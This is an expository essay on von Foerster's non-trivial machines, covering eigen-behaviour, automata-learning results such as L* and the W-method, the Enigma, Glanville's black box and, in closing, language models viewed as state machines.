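| 1 | B/10 and A/17 (to C/17); C/10 and B/17 (to D/19); D/10 and B/19 (to A/24) |
| 2 | A/10, D/17 and C/19 (through B/10); B/24 (through C/10); C/24 (through B/17) |

The cycle is therefore very stable. If someone changed the running machine's letter, its rule or both, it would be repeating CADAD again within two steps.

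An observer who has seen the cycle a few times can predict the next letter without knowing the table. She has to remember the last three letters, because D is sometimes followed by A and sometimes by C. In Bielefeld, von Foerster said that such stable patterns are the only thing we can rely on in an opaque machine.

Von Foerster also pointed out that an observer cannot tell from these stable results what produced them. Repeatedly taking fourth roots or tenth roots also leads to 1, so someone who sees only the 1 cannot tell which operation was used. The same is true of the cycle CADAD, which uses only five of the table's sixteen cells. If the four rules stay the same, the next-rule entries in the other eleven cells can be filled in 4¹¹, or 4,194,304, ways without affecting the cycle. An observer can therefore predict the closed machine perfectly without knowing which of these programs it has.

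### Why a finite machine must repeat itself

When the four-letter machine runs on its own output, it must eventually enter a cycle. Its current letter and rule determine the next letter and rule. There are only sixteen combinations, so one must recur by the seventeenth at the latest. The machine then repeats the steps that followed the first time, which lead back to that combination. The same reasoning applies to any closed deterministic machine with finitely many inputs and states.

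Different starting points can lead to different cycles. If the machine were stuck in rule 24, it would be trivial and would have two cycles. It would alternate between A and D if it started with A, and between B and C if it started with B. So trivial machines can have eigen-behaviours.

The reasoning also does not guarantee that the cycle will be short. In *Lively Artifacts*, Müggenburg describes another of Ashby's machines, the Grandfather Clock. It had fifty lamps, each behind a disc with four coloured sectors, and each disc turned depending on the positions of all the others. Ashby, who knew how it worked, used to watch its new patterns for hours. If the disc positions made up the machine's whole state, it had 4⁵⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. It would have had to repeat itself eventually, but at one change per second, a cycle through all of them would take about 4 × 10²² years.

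In Bielefeld, von Foerster stated the principle without restricting it to finite machines: "In every operationally closed system there arise Eigen behaviors." He credited this version to Francisco Varela and Joseph Goguen, but it conflicts with an example from the same lecture, the machine that adds two. If that machine starts with 5 and receives its own outputs, it produces 7, 9, 11 and so on, and never settles or repeats. Von Foerster also said in both lectures that some closed systems become chaotic and never repeat a value. The principle therefore needs a condition, and having finitely many states is sufficient.

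### From CADAD to handshakes

In *Lethology*, von Foerster applied the result to people in three steps, and asked whether to call the last one a leap. First, any closed network of non-trivial machines that act on one another can be treated as a single non-trivial machine acting on itself. Second, the network must therefore settle into an eigen-behaviour. Third, if the members of the network are people, their eigen-behaviour appears as the language they speak, the objects they name and the customs and rituals they keep.

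The first step is correct for finite deterministic machines. Suppose ten four-letter machines form a circle and each passes its output to its neighbour. A list of all ten letters and all ten rules describes the circle at any moment, and each list determines the next. The circle is therefore one machine with 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, combinations of letters and rules.

The second step also holds for such a circle, with the same caveat about time. Each additional machine multiplies the number of combinations by sixteen, so a large network might run longer than any society has existed before it had to repeat anything.

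The third step assumes that a society is closed in the same sense. But its members are born and die, the weather changes, and foreigners arrive with new words. A theorem about closed systems applies to a society only if all of this is counted as part of the system, and the system is then so large that nothing about the next thousand years follows from the theorem.

The kind of stability is also different. A finite machine in a cycle repeats everything it does, in the same order. In Bielefeld, von Foerster gave the examples of greeting people with a handshake or a bow, and of saying "Hello there" in one region and "Hi, y'all" in another. Two people may shake hands every time they meet and never have the same conversation twice. Only part of their behaviour is stable, and the argument about repeating cycles does not explain why that part settles while the rest keeps changing.

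A simple model shows what else is needed. Suppose two people meet every day, and each uses the greeting the other used the day before. If both bow on the first day, they will always bow, and if both offer a hand, they will always shake hands. But if one bows and the other offers a hand, they will swap greetings every day and never match. All three patterns are eigen-behaviours, but only the first two are shared customs. If only one person copies the other, and the other never changes, their greetings will match from the second day on.

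The model supports part of von Foerster's idea. Two people can settle on a common greeting without anyone prescribing it, and different pairs can settle on different greetings because they started differently. But whether a pair settles on one depends on how each person responds to the other, and closure alone does not determine that.

He applied the same idea to teaching. He said that through dialogue a teacher and a student come to an understanding "not of each, but of each other", and that the subject they discuss may be a means to this. He thought we cannot know how it happens. The rules of the greeting model are known, however, so anyone can follow day by day how a custom forms. A researcher who suspects that real people follow a similar rule can work out what behaviour would follow from it and compare that with what they do.

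## Does the argument from large numbers hold?

Von Foerster's imaginary computer tests one candidate machine at a time, so it needs 72 minutes for four billion candidates and far longer than the age of the universe for 10⁵⁷. But the effort depends on how many candidates each answer eliminates, as well as on how many there are. Suppose a friend thinks of a number between 1 and a million. Asking "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on may take almost a million questions, while asking whether it is above 500,000, and then halving the remaining range each time, takes at most twenty.

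### Identifying the four-letter machine by hand

In the easiest of von Foerster's three cases, the experimenter knows the machine's four rules but not the program that selects the next one. There are 4¹⁶, or 2³², possible programs, so identifying the right one takes 32 bits of information. Each answer is one of four letters and carries at most two bits, so she needs at least sixteen answers.

For this machine the minimum is slightly higher, because each letter can get only three different answers. Rules 19 and 24 both answer A with D, for example. Since 3²⁰ is less than 4¹⁶, no method can guarantee success with fewer than 21 answers. The first answer doesn't count towards the 21, because it depends only on the machine's starting rule.

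A run of 27 letters is enough to identify the machine if it starts in rule 10:

| She types | It answers | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| AA | BB | A leaves rule 10 in force |
| BAA | CCC | B changes 10 to 17; A leaves 17 in force |
| BBBA | DACB | B changes 17 to 19, 19 to 24 and 24 to 10 |
| CB | DA | C changes 10 to 19 |
| ABD | DCA | A leaves 24 in force |
| BC | CD | D changes 10 to 24 |
| AB | DA | A leaves 19 in force |
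| CA | BC | C changes 24 to 17 |
| CDDDC | AACBD | C changes 17 to 24; D changes 24 to 19, 19 to 17 and 17 to 10 |
| CC | BD | C changes 19 to 10 |

The first row works because only rule 10 answers A with B. The machine was therefore in rule 10 both times, and the second B alone reduces the candidates from about 4.3 billion to 1.1 billion. Some answers can be interpreted only after the next one. In the third row, the third B gets the answer C, which could come from rule 10 or rule 24. The next input, A, gets the answer B, so the machine is now in rule 10. Rule 10 would have sent it to rule 17 after the third B, so it must have been in rule 24.

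The experimenter does not have to choose her letters this well. Once she knows that A never changes the rule, she can identify which rule was in force by typing A and then B, because the answers are BC under rule 10, CD under 17, DA under 19 and DC under 24. To test an entry in the program, she can reach any rule with at most three Bs, type a letter, and then type A and B to identify the resulting rule. This takes at most six letters per entry, or fewer than a hundred altogether.

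The minimum number of answers grows slowly in von Foerster's harder cases. It is 221 for the 24⁹⁶ programs possible with 24 rules, and 4,096 for the 256¹⁰²⁴ programs in his last case. Someone typing one letter per second could collect 4,096 answers in 68 minutes. A real experiment would take longer, but the number of candidates alone is no reason to call the task transcomputational.

A combination lock with a ten-digit code has only about twice as many candidates as the four-letter machine, but its code is far harder to identify because each wrong guess rules out only that one code.

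### At most 32 wrong predictions

An observer can learn to predict a non-trivial machine, which von Foerster also called unpredictable, without choosing any of its inputs. She keeps a list of every program that fits the record so far. Before each of the machine's answers, she works out which letter each program on the list would produce and predicts the most common one. If she is wrong, at most half of the programs produced the right letter, so she crosses off at least half the list. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls a related strategy majority vote.

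If she knows the starting rule, the list begins with 2³² programs and can be halved only 32 times. She will therefore make at most 32 wrong predictions about the four-letter machine, however long it runs and whatever letters anyone types. For the machine with 256 rules, the limit is 8,192.

These limits don't include the work of counting the votes. A computer could handle four billion programs, but not 10²⁴⁶⁶. Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale, noted that keeping an explicit list is infeasible for most problems, although a shortcut sometimes gives the same result. Von Foerster's numbers are therefore an obstacle to methods that examine every candidate, but he did not show that every method must do so.

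### Angluin's L*

The best-known method that avoids the list is L*, from Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). The learner can ask two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, she asks what output the machine gives after a particular sequence of inputs, which she can find out by trying it. In an *equivalence query*, she presents a complete guess at the machine's tables and is either told that it is right or given a *counterexample*, an input sequence for which the guess gives the wrong output. Angluin called whoever answers both kinds of question a *minimally adequate teacher*.

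The learner records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs that brings the machine to some state, and each column for a further sequence that helps test which state it is in. If two rows contain the same answers, she provisionally treats them as the same state.

A learner can apply this method to the lamp that flashes on every fourth pull if she can reset it to its state just after a flash. She starts with a table that has one row, for no pulls, and one column, for the next pull. The first two pulls after a reset produce no flash, so her observations fit a one-state lamp that never flashes. She offers this as her first guess, and the teacher replies that four pulls produce a flash.

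She adds rows for one, two, three and four pulls. The rows for one and two pulls look the same, since the next pull is dark in both cases. But one pull later they differ, because the lamp then flashes in one case and not in the other. The table is not *consistent*, and she repairs it by adding a column for the second pull from each row. The rows for no pulls and one pull now look the same but differ one pull later, so she adds a third column:

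| Pulls since the reset | Next pull | Second pull | Third pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | dark | dark |
| 1 | dark | dark | flash |
| 2 | dark | flash | dark |
| 3 | flash | dark | dark |
| 4 | dark | dark | dark |
| 5 | dark | dark | flash |

The table must also be *closed*, meaning that one more input from any listed state must lead to a row that matches a listed state. If it doesn't, the new row becomes another state. Here the table is closed and has four different rows, so there are four states. The row for four pulls matches the row for none, so the fourth pull leads back to the start. The teacher confirms this guess. In total, the learner has asked for eight outputs and made two guesses.

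Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, give the cost of the fastest successors of L*. For a machine with n states and k inputs, they need on the order of

kn² + n log m

output queries, where m is the length of the longest counterexample, and at most n − 1 equivalence queries. One of these successors, L#, arranges the answers in a tree and looks for pairs of states that have responded differently to the same inputs. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) contains a proof of a query limit for L# that a computer has checked.

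For a machine with 100 states and ten inputs, kn² is 100,000. Such a machine has 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible next-state tables. L* and its successors don't have to test nearly all of these because they build the table one state at a time.

### Doing without the reset

L* assumes that the learner can return the machine to its starting state before every query. Easwaran (2005), in *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification*, calls this a strong assumption. Rivest and Schapire (1993), in *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences*, removed it. Their learner gives the machine a fixed series of inputs, called a *homing sequence*, to find out which state it ends in. This lets her recognise when the machine has returned to a state from which she has experimented before, even though she can't send it back to the start.

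The learner doesn't know the machine, so it has no homing sequence to start with. Rivest and Schapire's algorithm picks a trial sequence and treats it as a homing sequence. Whenever the trial sequence produces the same outputs, the algorithm treats the machine as being in the same state afterwards, and it runs a separate copy of L* for each series of outputs. If the same experiment later gives two different results from what should be one state, the trial sequence was too short, and the algorithm extends it.

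Rivest and Schapire also found methods that need no equivalence queries for *permutation automata*, in which no input takes two different states to the same state. Von Foerster's four-letter machine is one, because each letter moves the rule a fixed number of columns along the table. The learner still needs some limit on the machine's size, since a permutation automaton can contain a counter that affects the output only after many inputs.

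### When nobody can confirm a guess

The teacher is a larger assumption than the reset. Angluin (1988) considered machines that accept exactly one string of n zeros and ones. These machines work like locks and have n + 2 states. Angluin proved that a learner who can try any string and have any guess about the machine confirmed or rejected, but gets no counterexamples, may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. If the string has 20 digits, the machine has 22 states and the learner may need 1,048,575 queries. With counterexamples, she could guess that the machine accepts nothing, and the teacher would have to reply with the string itself.

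L* therefore doesn't answer von Foerster if the teacher must already know the machine. The simplest substitute for an outsider working alone is to test each guess on random input sequences. If a guess is wrong for at least 1% of sequences, the chance that it will pass 500 random tests is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The outsider gets tables that are probably approximately correct, meaning that they will probably fail on few sequences like those she tried. But she would also conclude that a combination lock never opens, because that guess is right for almost every random sequence and wrong only for the one that opens the lock.

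Random inputs work much better when they soon take the machine through all its states. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* explains that the learner then needs neither the teacher nor the reset. A lock doesn't meet this condition, because random key presses almost never reach its last state. In *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks*, Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1996) allowed any arrangement of states but assumed that the outputs were random, and found efficient methods for typical machines of this kind. Fischer and Cretu also chose outputs at random for their versions of the Ashby Box, so a machine can bewilder its users and still be easy for an algorithm to learn.

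The W-method, which T. S. Chow published in 1978, is a more systematic substitute for the teacher. The tester takes the machine to each state in her guess, tries every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs from there, and then applies further inputs to check which state the machine has reached. If the machine passes every test and has at most k more states than her guess, the guess is right.

For the four-letter machine, suppose the tester can reset it to rule 10. She can then reach the four rules by typing nothing, B, C or D, and check the result with A and B. The number of sequences she has to try depends on how many extra states she wants to rule out:

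| Extra states allowed for | Sequences to try |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 69 |
| 2 | 277 |
| 3 | 1,109 |
| 10 | about 18 million |
| 20 | about 19 trillion |

Each extra state the tester allows for multiplies the work by about four, the number of possible inputs. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager write that allowing for more than three extra states is typically not feasible, and that assuming so few is usually unrealistic. The tester can find the machine's program in under a hundred letters, but she can't feasibly prove that the machine has no other states unless she has some other reason to believe it.

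### When the observer can only watch

Identifying a machine from a record that others have made is harder than identifying it by choosing the inputs oneself. In 1978, Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest machine that fits a given record is NP-hard, which places it in a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The problem becomes easy if the record covers every input sequence up to a certain length, but hard again if even a small fraction of those sequences is missing. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth showed in the Journal of the ACM in 1993 that finding a machine reasonably close in size to the smallest is also hard.

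These results leave open whether an observer could predict the machine using some other description of it. In *Cryptographic limitations on learning Boolean formulae and finite automata* (1994), Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that if certain public-key ciphers are secure, no efficient method, whatever description it uses, can learn to predict all finite-state machines from random examples, even slightly better than by guessing. They constructed machines that in effect decrypt messages. With a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt as many messages as they like and so collect any number of examples of encrypted messages with their contents. A method that learned from such examples to predict the machine's output could also read other people's messages.

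This result supports von Foerster better than his own numbers do, because it applies to every efficient method and to prediction as well as identification. It does not contradict the limit of 32 wrong predictions, since counting the votes may take far too long. It concerns only the hardest machines and an observer who cannot choose the inputs. Gold's result has the same restriction. A learner with a teacher and a reset can use L* to identify Kearns and Valiant's machines in a number of steps that grows only as a power of their size.

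### What current tools can learn

Engineers now use the successors of L* on working software and industrial equipment. According to *Model learning*, a 2017 survey, the most efficient algorithms all followed Angluin's scheme of a learner and a teacher. In practice, tests like Chow's usually take the place of the teacher, and they account for most of the inputs.

Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, examined ten server programs for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. They sent the servers up to 94 kinds of message and learned 33 state machines from the replies. Seven of the ten programs broke the rules of a recent security extension. In one of them, an attacker could run commands on the server without logging in.

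The researchers learned only the opening phase of each connection, with the extension switched on. They thought learning the complete SSH machine was infeasible, partly because the protocol normally allows optional messages at almost any point.

The number of inputs can be large even for small machines. *Automata Learning* (2025) gives figures for programs that pass messages between devices using the MQTT protocol, and for GnuTLS, which encrypts internet connections. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, used models of components in ASML's lithography machines, which print the patterns on computer chips:

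| System | States in the model | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| MQTT program emqtt | 7 | 35,583, with 919 resets |
| GnuTLS | 11 | 188,005, with 52,076 resets |
| MQTT program mosquitto | 18 | 163,290, with 2,176 resets |
| ASML component | 115 | more than 1 million |

With a budget of a million inputs and resets, ordinary L# found only 27 of the ASML component's 115 states. A version that stopped each experiment at the first error message found 73. When Kruger, Junges and Rot gave the learner a complete description of which input sequences cause errors, it found all 115 with an average of 8,368 inputs and resets. They did not think engineers could realistically get such a description for the ASML components. For the internet security protocol TLS, they could derive a partial description from the published specification, and even that reduced the effort. They also say that learning a complete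 model of a large real system is often not possible within a day.

Dividing a system into parts can reduce the work much more. Five components with ten states each may have 100,000 states combined but only 50 when studied separately. In one set of tests in *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025), learning five-component systems as a whole took about 15 million input steps and 221 seconds on average. Learning the components separately took about 2,800 steps and half a second, not counting steps spent testing guesses. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes a method that finds the division automatically and needs up to 100,000 times fewer membership queries than learning the whole system.

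Engineers often want to know only whether a system can do something it shouldn't, so they can stop once they find a case. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, simulated 77 protocol programs and controllers and checked every intermediate model against the safety rules instead of waiting for the final one. Where the full model could be learned, they found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed to learn it first. In a difficult set of industrial examples, they found 94% of the violations, even though some of the models were too large to complete. A violation is certain once the real system has repeated it, even if the model was incomplete, but finding no violations doesn't prove that there are none because, as Pellen and colleagues note, engineers seldom have a realistic limit on the number of states.

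### Counting states instead of machines

Von Foerster's large numbers are counts of possible machines, but the effort required by L* and its successors depends mainly on the number of states in the machine being learned. His machine with 256 rules has 256 states, however many programs it might have. That is about twice as many states as the ASML component has.

Some systems have so many states that von Foerster's conclusion does follow. Ashby's Grandfather Clock, for example, may have had 4⁵⁰ states. Even a computer that recorded a billion states per second would take 40 trillion years to list them all. Filling in a table state by state for such a machine is transcomputational, even with a perfect teacher.

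An observer can still work out a machine with a huge number of states if the states follow a simple pattern. One example is a ring of 100 lamps behind a screen with one window. The observer can turn the ring one place to the left or right, or flip the switch of the lamp in the window. The ring has 2¹⁰⁰ states. But whatever she does before looking through the window, she will see one of the 100 lamps in either its original setting or the opposite one, so she can make only 200 different tests. Rivest and Schapire call the number of different tests a machine's *diversity*. In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, they give a method for permutation automata, such as the ring, whose running time depends on the diversity instead of the number of states.

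The choice of outputs also matters. Bäumer and colleagues point out that an observer able to read a server's processor could distinguish exponentially many states but would gain little insight from them. They recorded only the server's replies and got a much smaller machine, from which they could see where the server's security failed.

Whether a machine is analytically indeterminable therefore depends on the observer as well as the machine. Von Foerster's claim that the identification problem is unsolvable holds without exception only for an observer who knows no upper limit on the machine's number of states and wants proof that her tables are complete. If she knows a limit, can choose the inputs and can return the machine to any state, she can always identify it in principle. She may still run out of time if the machine behaves like a lock, or has a vast number of states and no pattern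 she can use.

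## Is a non-trivial machine a good model of a person?

A machine that no observer could ever work out would not necessarily resemble a person. Von Foerster used the same vocabulary for people and machines. In his lecture for Luhmann, he described children as "completely surprising fellows", one of whom might answer "green" when asked what 2 × 3 is, and then discussed machines that are also unpredictable. But a non-trivial machine is deterministic, and its maker can calculate each of its answers. Since 2003, several of von Foerster's readers have asked whether such a machine can model a person whose answers are free or spontaneous.

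### Who is surprised

Shortly before von Foerster died in 2002, the British architect and cybernetician Ranulph Glanville visited him and suggested that his life's work had been about wonder. Von Foerster agreed. In *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air* (2003), Glanville presented the non-trivial machine as a source of surprise. Anyone who knows a trivial machine's table has nothing more to learn about it, but a non-trivial machine may do something new at any time, so the people who deal with it have to keep learning and are never fully in control.

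Von Foerster had performed as a magician when he was a teenager. A magic trick amazes the audience but not the magician. In 1956, Ashby wrote that conjuring looks miraculous only because the audience cannot observe everything that matters, and he thought the brain's foresight and intelligence might look miraculous for the same reason. Glanville himself added this condition in a later paper, *Personal Wonder*, where the machine is unpredictable to an outside observer who cannot see its inner workings.

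The machine can therefore model one feature of the boy's answer, that his teacher did not expect it. The teacher's surprise is not evidence about whether the boy answered freely.

### The Enigma machine

Thomas Fischer, who later rebuilt the Ashby Box with Andrei Cretu, explored this difference in 2014 using the example of the Enigma, the machine the German armed forces used to encipher messages before and during the Second World War. It looks like a typewriter with 26 keys and 26 small lamps, one for each letter. Pressing a key sends a current through a row of irregularly wired rotors and back through them by another route, lighting one of the lamps. A plugboard also swaps pairs of letters.

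Each key press also turns the first rotor by a twenty-sixth of a turn, so the next letter passes through different wiring. Once in every full turn, the first rotor moves the second on by one place, and the second moves the third in a similar way. With three of the standard rotors set to A and nothing in the plugboard, pressing A five times gives BDZGO. A receiver who starts an identical machine from the same setting and types BDZGO gets AAAAA, because the wiring works in both directions.

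The Enigma fits the 1970 definition. The keys are its inputs, the lamps its outputs and the rotor positions its internal state. Nobody considers it spontaneous, even though its output is very hard for an outsider to predict. Anyone who has the settings can calculate every letter.

Fischer accepted that an outsider can determine neither the non-trivial machine nor the schoolboy. But he objected that von Foerster put the two in one category without asking whether the machine could give the boy's answers, which Fischer thought it could not. The makers of an Enigma fix its possible inputs, states and outputs, and using it never adds to them, so it will never light up a Chinese character. People can extend or narrow their own range. They can refuse to answer yes or no to a yes-or-no question, or answer a sum with a colour. A teacher who sets a sum is already asking the pupil to keep to numbers,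 and a pupil who says "green" has not agreed to that. Fischer concluded that the non-trivial machine is at best a crude model of human inventiveness.

The Enigma proves that being unpredictable to outsiders is not enough for spontaneity. Fischer's point about fixed ranges is less secure, because it depends on what counts as an output. If each output is a whole answer, a machine that can only give numbers cannot say "green", but if each output is a letter, it can print "green" as easily as "seven". English speakers likewise make everything they say from about 44 speech sounds. Fischer also thought engineers could build machines that vary their own range, for example by changing the resolution at which they take in sound or images. He had therefore not found a difference between people and machines in general.

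He had found that it is difficult to model a particular person as a finite-state machine. The machine needs complete lists of inputs and outputs from the start, and nobody could list everything a six-year-old will one day be able to notice or say.

The Enigma is also a poor model of a person because its rotors advance in the same way whichever key the operator presses. An insult and an apology of equal length would leave it in the same state. Von Foerster's four-letter machine is closer to a person in this respect, because the inputs B and C change its rule in different ways.

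### The regular part of the system

An operator could set up an Enigma with ten plugboard cables and three rotors chosen from five in about 1.6 × 10²⁰ ways. At a million settings per second, von Foerster's imaginary computer would take about five million years to try them all. Codebreakers read Enigma messages within hours or days because they knew how the machine worked and how people used it.

Commercial versions of the Enigma machine were on sale in the 1920s. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the military rotors, using documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. He also exploited the instruction that operators encipher each message's three-letter key twice. In Britain, Turing and his colleagues relied on guesses about a message's contents. A weather station might send a report in nearly the same words every morning, and a guessed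 phrase let their machines reject many settings at once. Some operators also made the work easier by choosing keys such as a girlfriend's name or neighbouring letters on the keyboard.

In this case the people were easier to predict than the machine. That does not make the operators trivial machines, since they were regular only in a few habits at work. But it counts against the view that people are unpredictable and machines are not. It also suggests asking which of a person's actions an observer can predict, and from what information.

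### A box that nobody opens

Glanville focused on the observer rather than the machine. In *Behind the Curtain* (1997), he described the black box as something an observer invents to explain a change. She sees one thing go in and another come out, and supposes a mechanism between them. Suppose inputs of 1, 3 and 5 give outputs of 3, 5 and 7. She will probably conclude that the box adds two and expect 9 when she enters 7. Glanville called this rule her *functional description*. She devised the rule, and the box's next output may not fit it. In *Behaving Well* (2003), he placed the cause of the behaviour in the observer's account of what she has seen.

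Engineers speak of "whitening" a black box when they have worked out how it behaves. Glanville argued in *Darkening the Black Box* (2009) that this is an illusion, because a box that has behaved consistently so far may not continue to. We can check whether a description of the box works, but we can't establish that it is true. He also thought that every box might contain further boxes, each with its own observer.

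Glanville at first called the non-trivial machine a variant of the black box, but by 2012, in *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, he was warning readers not to confuse the two. Von Foerster shows his audience the non-trivial machine's tables, so the machine is open, and his account leaves out the observer. Nobody can open Glanville's black box, and its observer is always involved. The black box may also look trivial for years and then turn out not to be.

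Events supported Glanville's caution about past success. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigmas on its Atlantic submarines, and British codebreakers could read almost none of that traffic until December. They recovered with the help of documents from a captured submarine. Their knowledge was provisional but still good enough to act on.

In his thought experiment nobody can open the box, but some real systems can be opened. Someone with a captured Enigma can take out a rotor, apply a battery to each of its 26 contacts in turn and record where the current comes out. This treats the rotor as a smaller black box, as Glanville would expect, but the results improve her predictions whether or not she investigates further. A brain is much harder to examine, but what researchers learn from examining it may improve their predictions even if it never amounts to complete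 knowledge of a mind.

### Two tables and a loop

Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, split the non-trivial machine into its output function and its next-state function. Neither function ever changes, so each is a trivial machine, and a non-trivial machine is two trivial ones joined together. Nizami concluded that every black box contains at least two "white" boxes, and that such boxes might be the ultimate source of the mind.

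How the parts are joined matters more than Nizami's summary suggests. Joining trivial machines in a row makes another trivial machine. For example, a machine that adds two, followed by one that doubles, always turns 5 into 14. A non-trivial machine also needs a loop, in which something stores the next state and returns it to both tables at the next step. A delay line can do this in an electronic circuit, and the ratchet does it in the pull-cord light.

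With that addition, Nizami's point is that unpredictability alone gives no reason to infer anything beyond a mechanism, since two fixed tables and a place to store one value are enough to make a machine unpredictable to an outsider. This does not establish that minds are built this way, because every finite-state machine splits into two tables by definition, and a mind may not be a finite-state machine.

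Nizami also used the distinction to explain a change in Glanville's views. In 1982 Glanville thought that a second observer could ignore the first and deal directly with the box. In 2009 he treated the first observer and the box as a single unit. Nizami argued that the box and observer in the 1982 account behave like trivial machines, which do not change when they interact, while those in the 2009 account behave like non-trivial machines, which do. For example, a psychologist who interviews a child may change what the child will tell the next psychologist. Nizami also held that no outsider could then tell the box and observer apart. That does not follow, because the second psychologist can still talk to the child alone, even if the first interview has changed the child.

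### The calculator with a hidden tape

If a machine is opaque to one observer and plain to another, its non-triviality might seem to lie in the eye of the observer. Ashby's example of a calculator with a magnetic tape helps to separate what varies from what does not. At a certain moment the calculator will give 1 or 2, depending on how a spot on its tape is magnetised. Ten minutes earlier, an operator either closed a switch or left it open, and this set the spot:

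| Switch ten minutes ago | Tape now | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| closed | + | 1 |
| open | − | 2 |

As with the dog that feared cars, an observer who cannot see the tape has to use the past to predict the answer, and will say that the calculator has memory. An observer who can see the tape through a window can predict the answer without knowing about the switch. Ashby thought that the two would not really disagree, because one means the calculator with its tape and the other means the calculator without it.

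The window changes what she can predict, but not what the calculator does. If the operator had left the switch open, the answer would have been 2 instead of 1, whether or not anyone could see the tape. The calculator is therefore non-trivial even with the window.

The calculator becomes trivial only if the observer draws its boundary differently, for example by treating the tape as something outside the calculator that feeds it a + or a −. The calculator then simply turns + into 1 and − into 2, and the history belongs to the tape.

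### Undecidable questions

Von Foerster based human freedom on undecidable questions, not on the non-trivial machine. In his Paris lecture on ethics, he distinguished between decidable questions and questions that are undecidable in principle. A question is decidable if the framework in which someone asks it already fixes the answer, however long it takes to find. He counted Fermat's Last Theorem as decidable, although nobody had yet proved it. Andrew Wiles did so a few years later. His undecidable questions included how the universe began and whether he was a part of the universe or apart from it. He held that only undecidable questions leave us anything to decide, and that the complement of necessity is choice, not chance. Because nothing compels one answer to an undecidable question, we are free to choose and responsible for what we choose.

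Glanville wrote in a 2012 article that undecidable questions behave like the non-trivial machine and decidable ones like the trivial machine. The comparison fails by von Foerster's own test. An Enigma's wiring, its setting and the next key pressed already determine which lamp will light next. An outsider may be unable to find the answer, but she is not free to choose it, so in von Foerster's terms the question is difficult but decidable.

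The machine therefore cannot model the freedom that von Foerster attributed to people, and adding chance would not help. A pull-cord light whose worn cord slips at random is less predictable than one with a sound cord, but no freer. Many philosophers hold that even a fully determined action can be free if it comes from the person's own reasons. On that view, a friend who would certainly refuse a bribe refuses it freely because she acts on her own reasons. But the two tables of a non-trivial machine do not represent reasons.

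### A limit on claims to know another mind

The best defence of von Foerster is that he needed the distinction only to describe the position of someone trying to understand another person, and to warn her against claiming to understand them completely. For that purpose, the machine need not resemble a person. It is enough that *she* cannot determine the other person's workings from what she has observed. Whether the other person is deterministic doesn't matter, so the Enigma's lack of spontaneity is no longer an objection. The Enigma also illustrates the warning, since German commanders could see no way of working it out and wrongly concluded that nobody else could.

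Von Foerster's lectures support this reading. He told the family therapists in his Paris audience that nobody can know whether a murderer was insane. He said we have only what each person, including the expert, says about it, and each is responsible for saying it. Glanville wrote in 1997 that people who pretend to know what goes on in someone else stop respecting that person. He preferred conversation, in which both people keep testing their ideas of each other without treating them as facts.

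The defence works against a therapist who takes a diagnosis for complete knowledge of a client, but it does not make all claims about other people equally well founded. An expert who says that a patient hears voices may have asked him about it twenty times, and one who predicts that he will stop taking his medicine can turn out to be wrong. Von Foerster is right, in his remark about the murderer, that the expert must answer for her judgement, but the remark is too sweeping if it means that evidence cannot make one judgement better than another.

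Ignorance also can't be the reason for respecting someone. If it were, a sealed Enigma machine would deserve respect, and a woman would owe her husband less respect as she got to know him better. Fischer (2019), in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, dealt with this by separating the ethical advice from the arithmetic. He rejected the claim that even modest attempts to know something require astronomical amounts of computation, but he still recommended, on openly ethical grounds, that people trying to know something should not insist on being in control. A therapist who follows this advice will ask a client what he wants even when she is almost sure of the answer.

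## Language models as machines with a history

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in a text and calculates how likely each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) is. The calculation uses billions of numbers called *weights*, which the developers set by training the model on huge amounts of text. A separate step then picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

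Whether such a system is trivial depends on where the observer draws its boundary, as it did with Ashby's calculator and its tape:

| What counts as the machine | Input | Internal state |
|---|---|---|
| The model with fixed weights | the whole text so far | none |
| A chat | the user's latest message | the conversation so far |
| An assistant with memory and tools | the user's latest message | the conversation, stored notes, and whatever the tools have changed |
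| A model that continues to train | the latest message or training example | all of these and the weights |

### From a text to the next token

A language model with fixed weights is a trivial machine if the program always picks the most likely token, because the same text then always leads to the same next token, no matter how many other texts the model has processed in between. Most services instead draw the token at random, with a setting called *temperature* that controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. The output then varies, but the probabilities still depend only on the text.

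A trivial machine is easy to work out only if it has few inputs or follows a pattern that the observer can find. Von Foerster listed trivial machines as analytically determinable, which is true of a machine with four letters. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), far more than the 10⁶¹⁶ machines in his hardest case. Nobody can fill in a table of that size one entry at a time, even though it has only one row.

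Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most likely token and the answers should match. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He traced the cause to arithmetic. He asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

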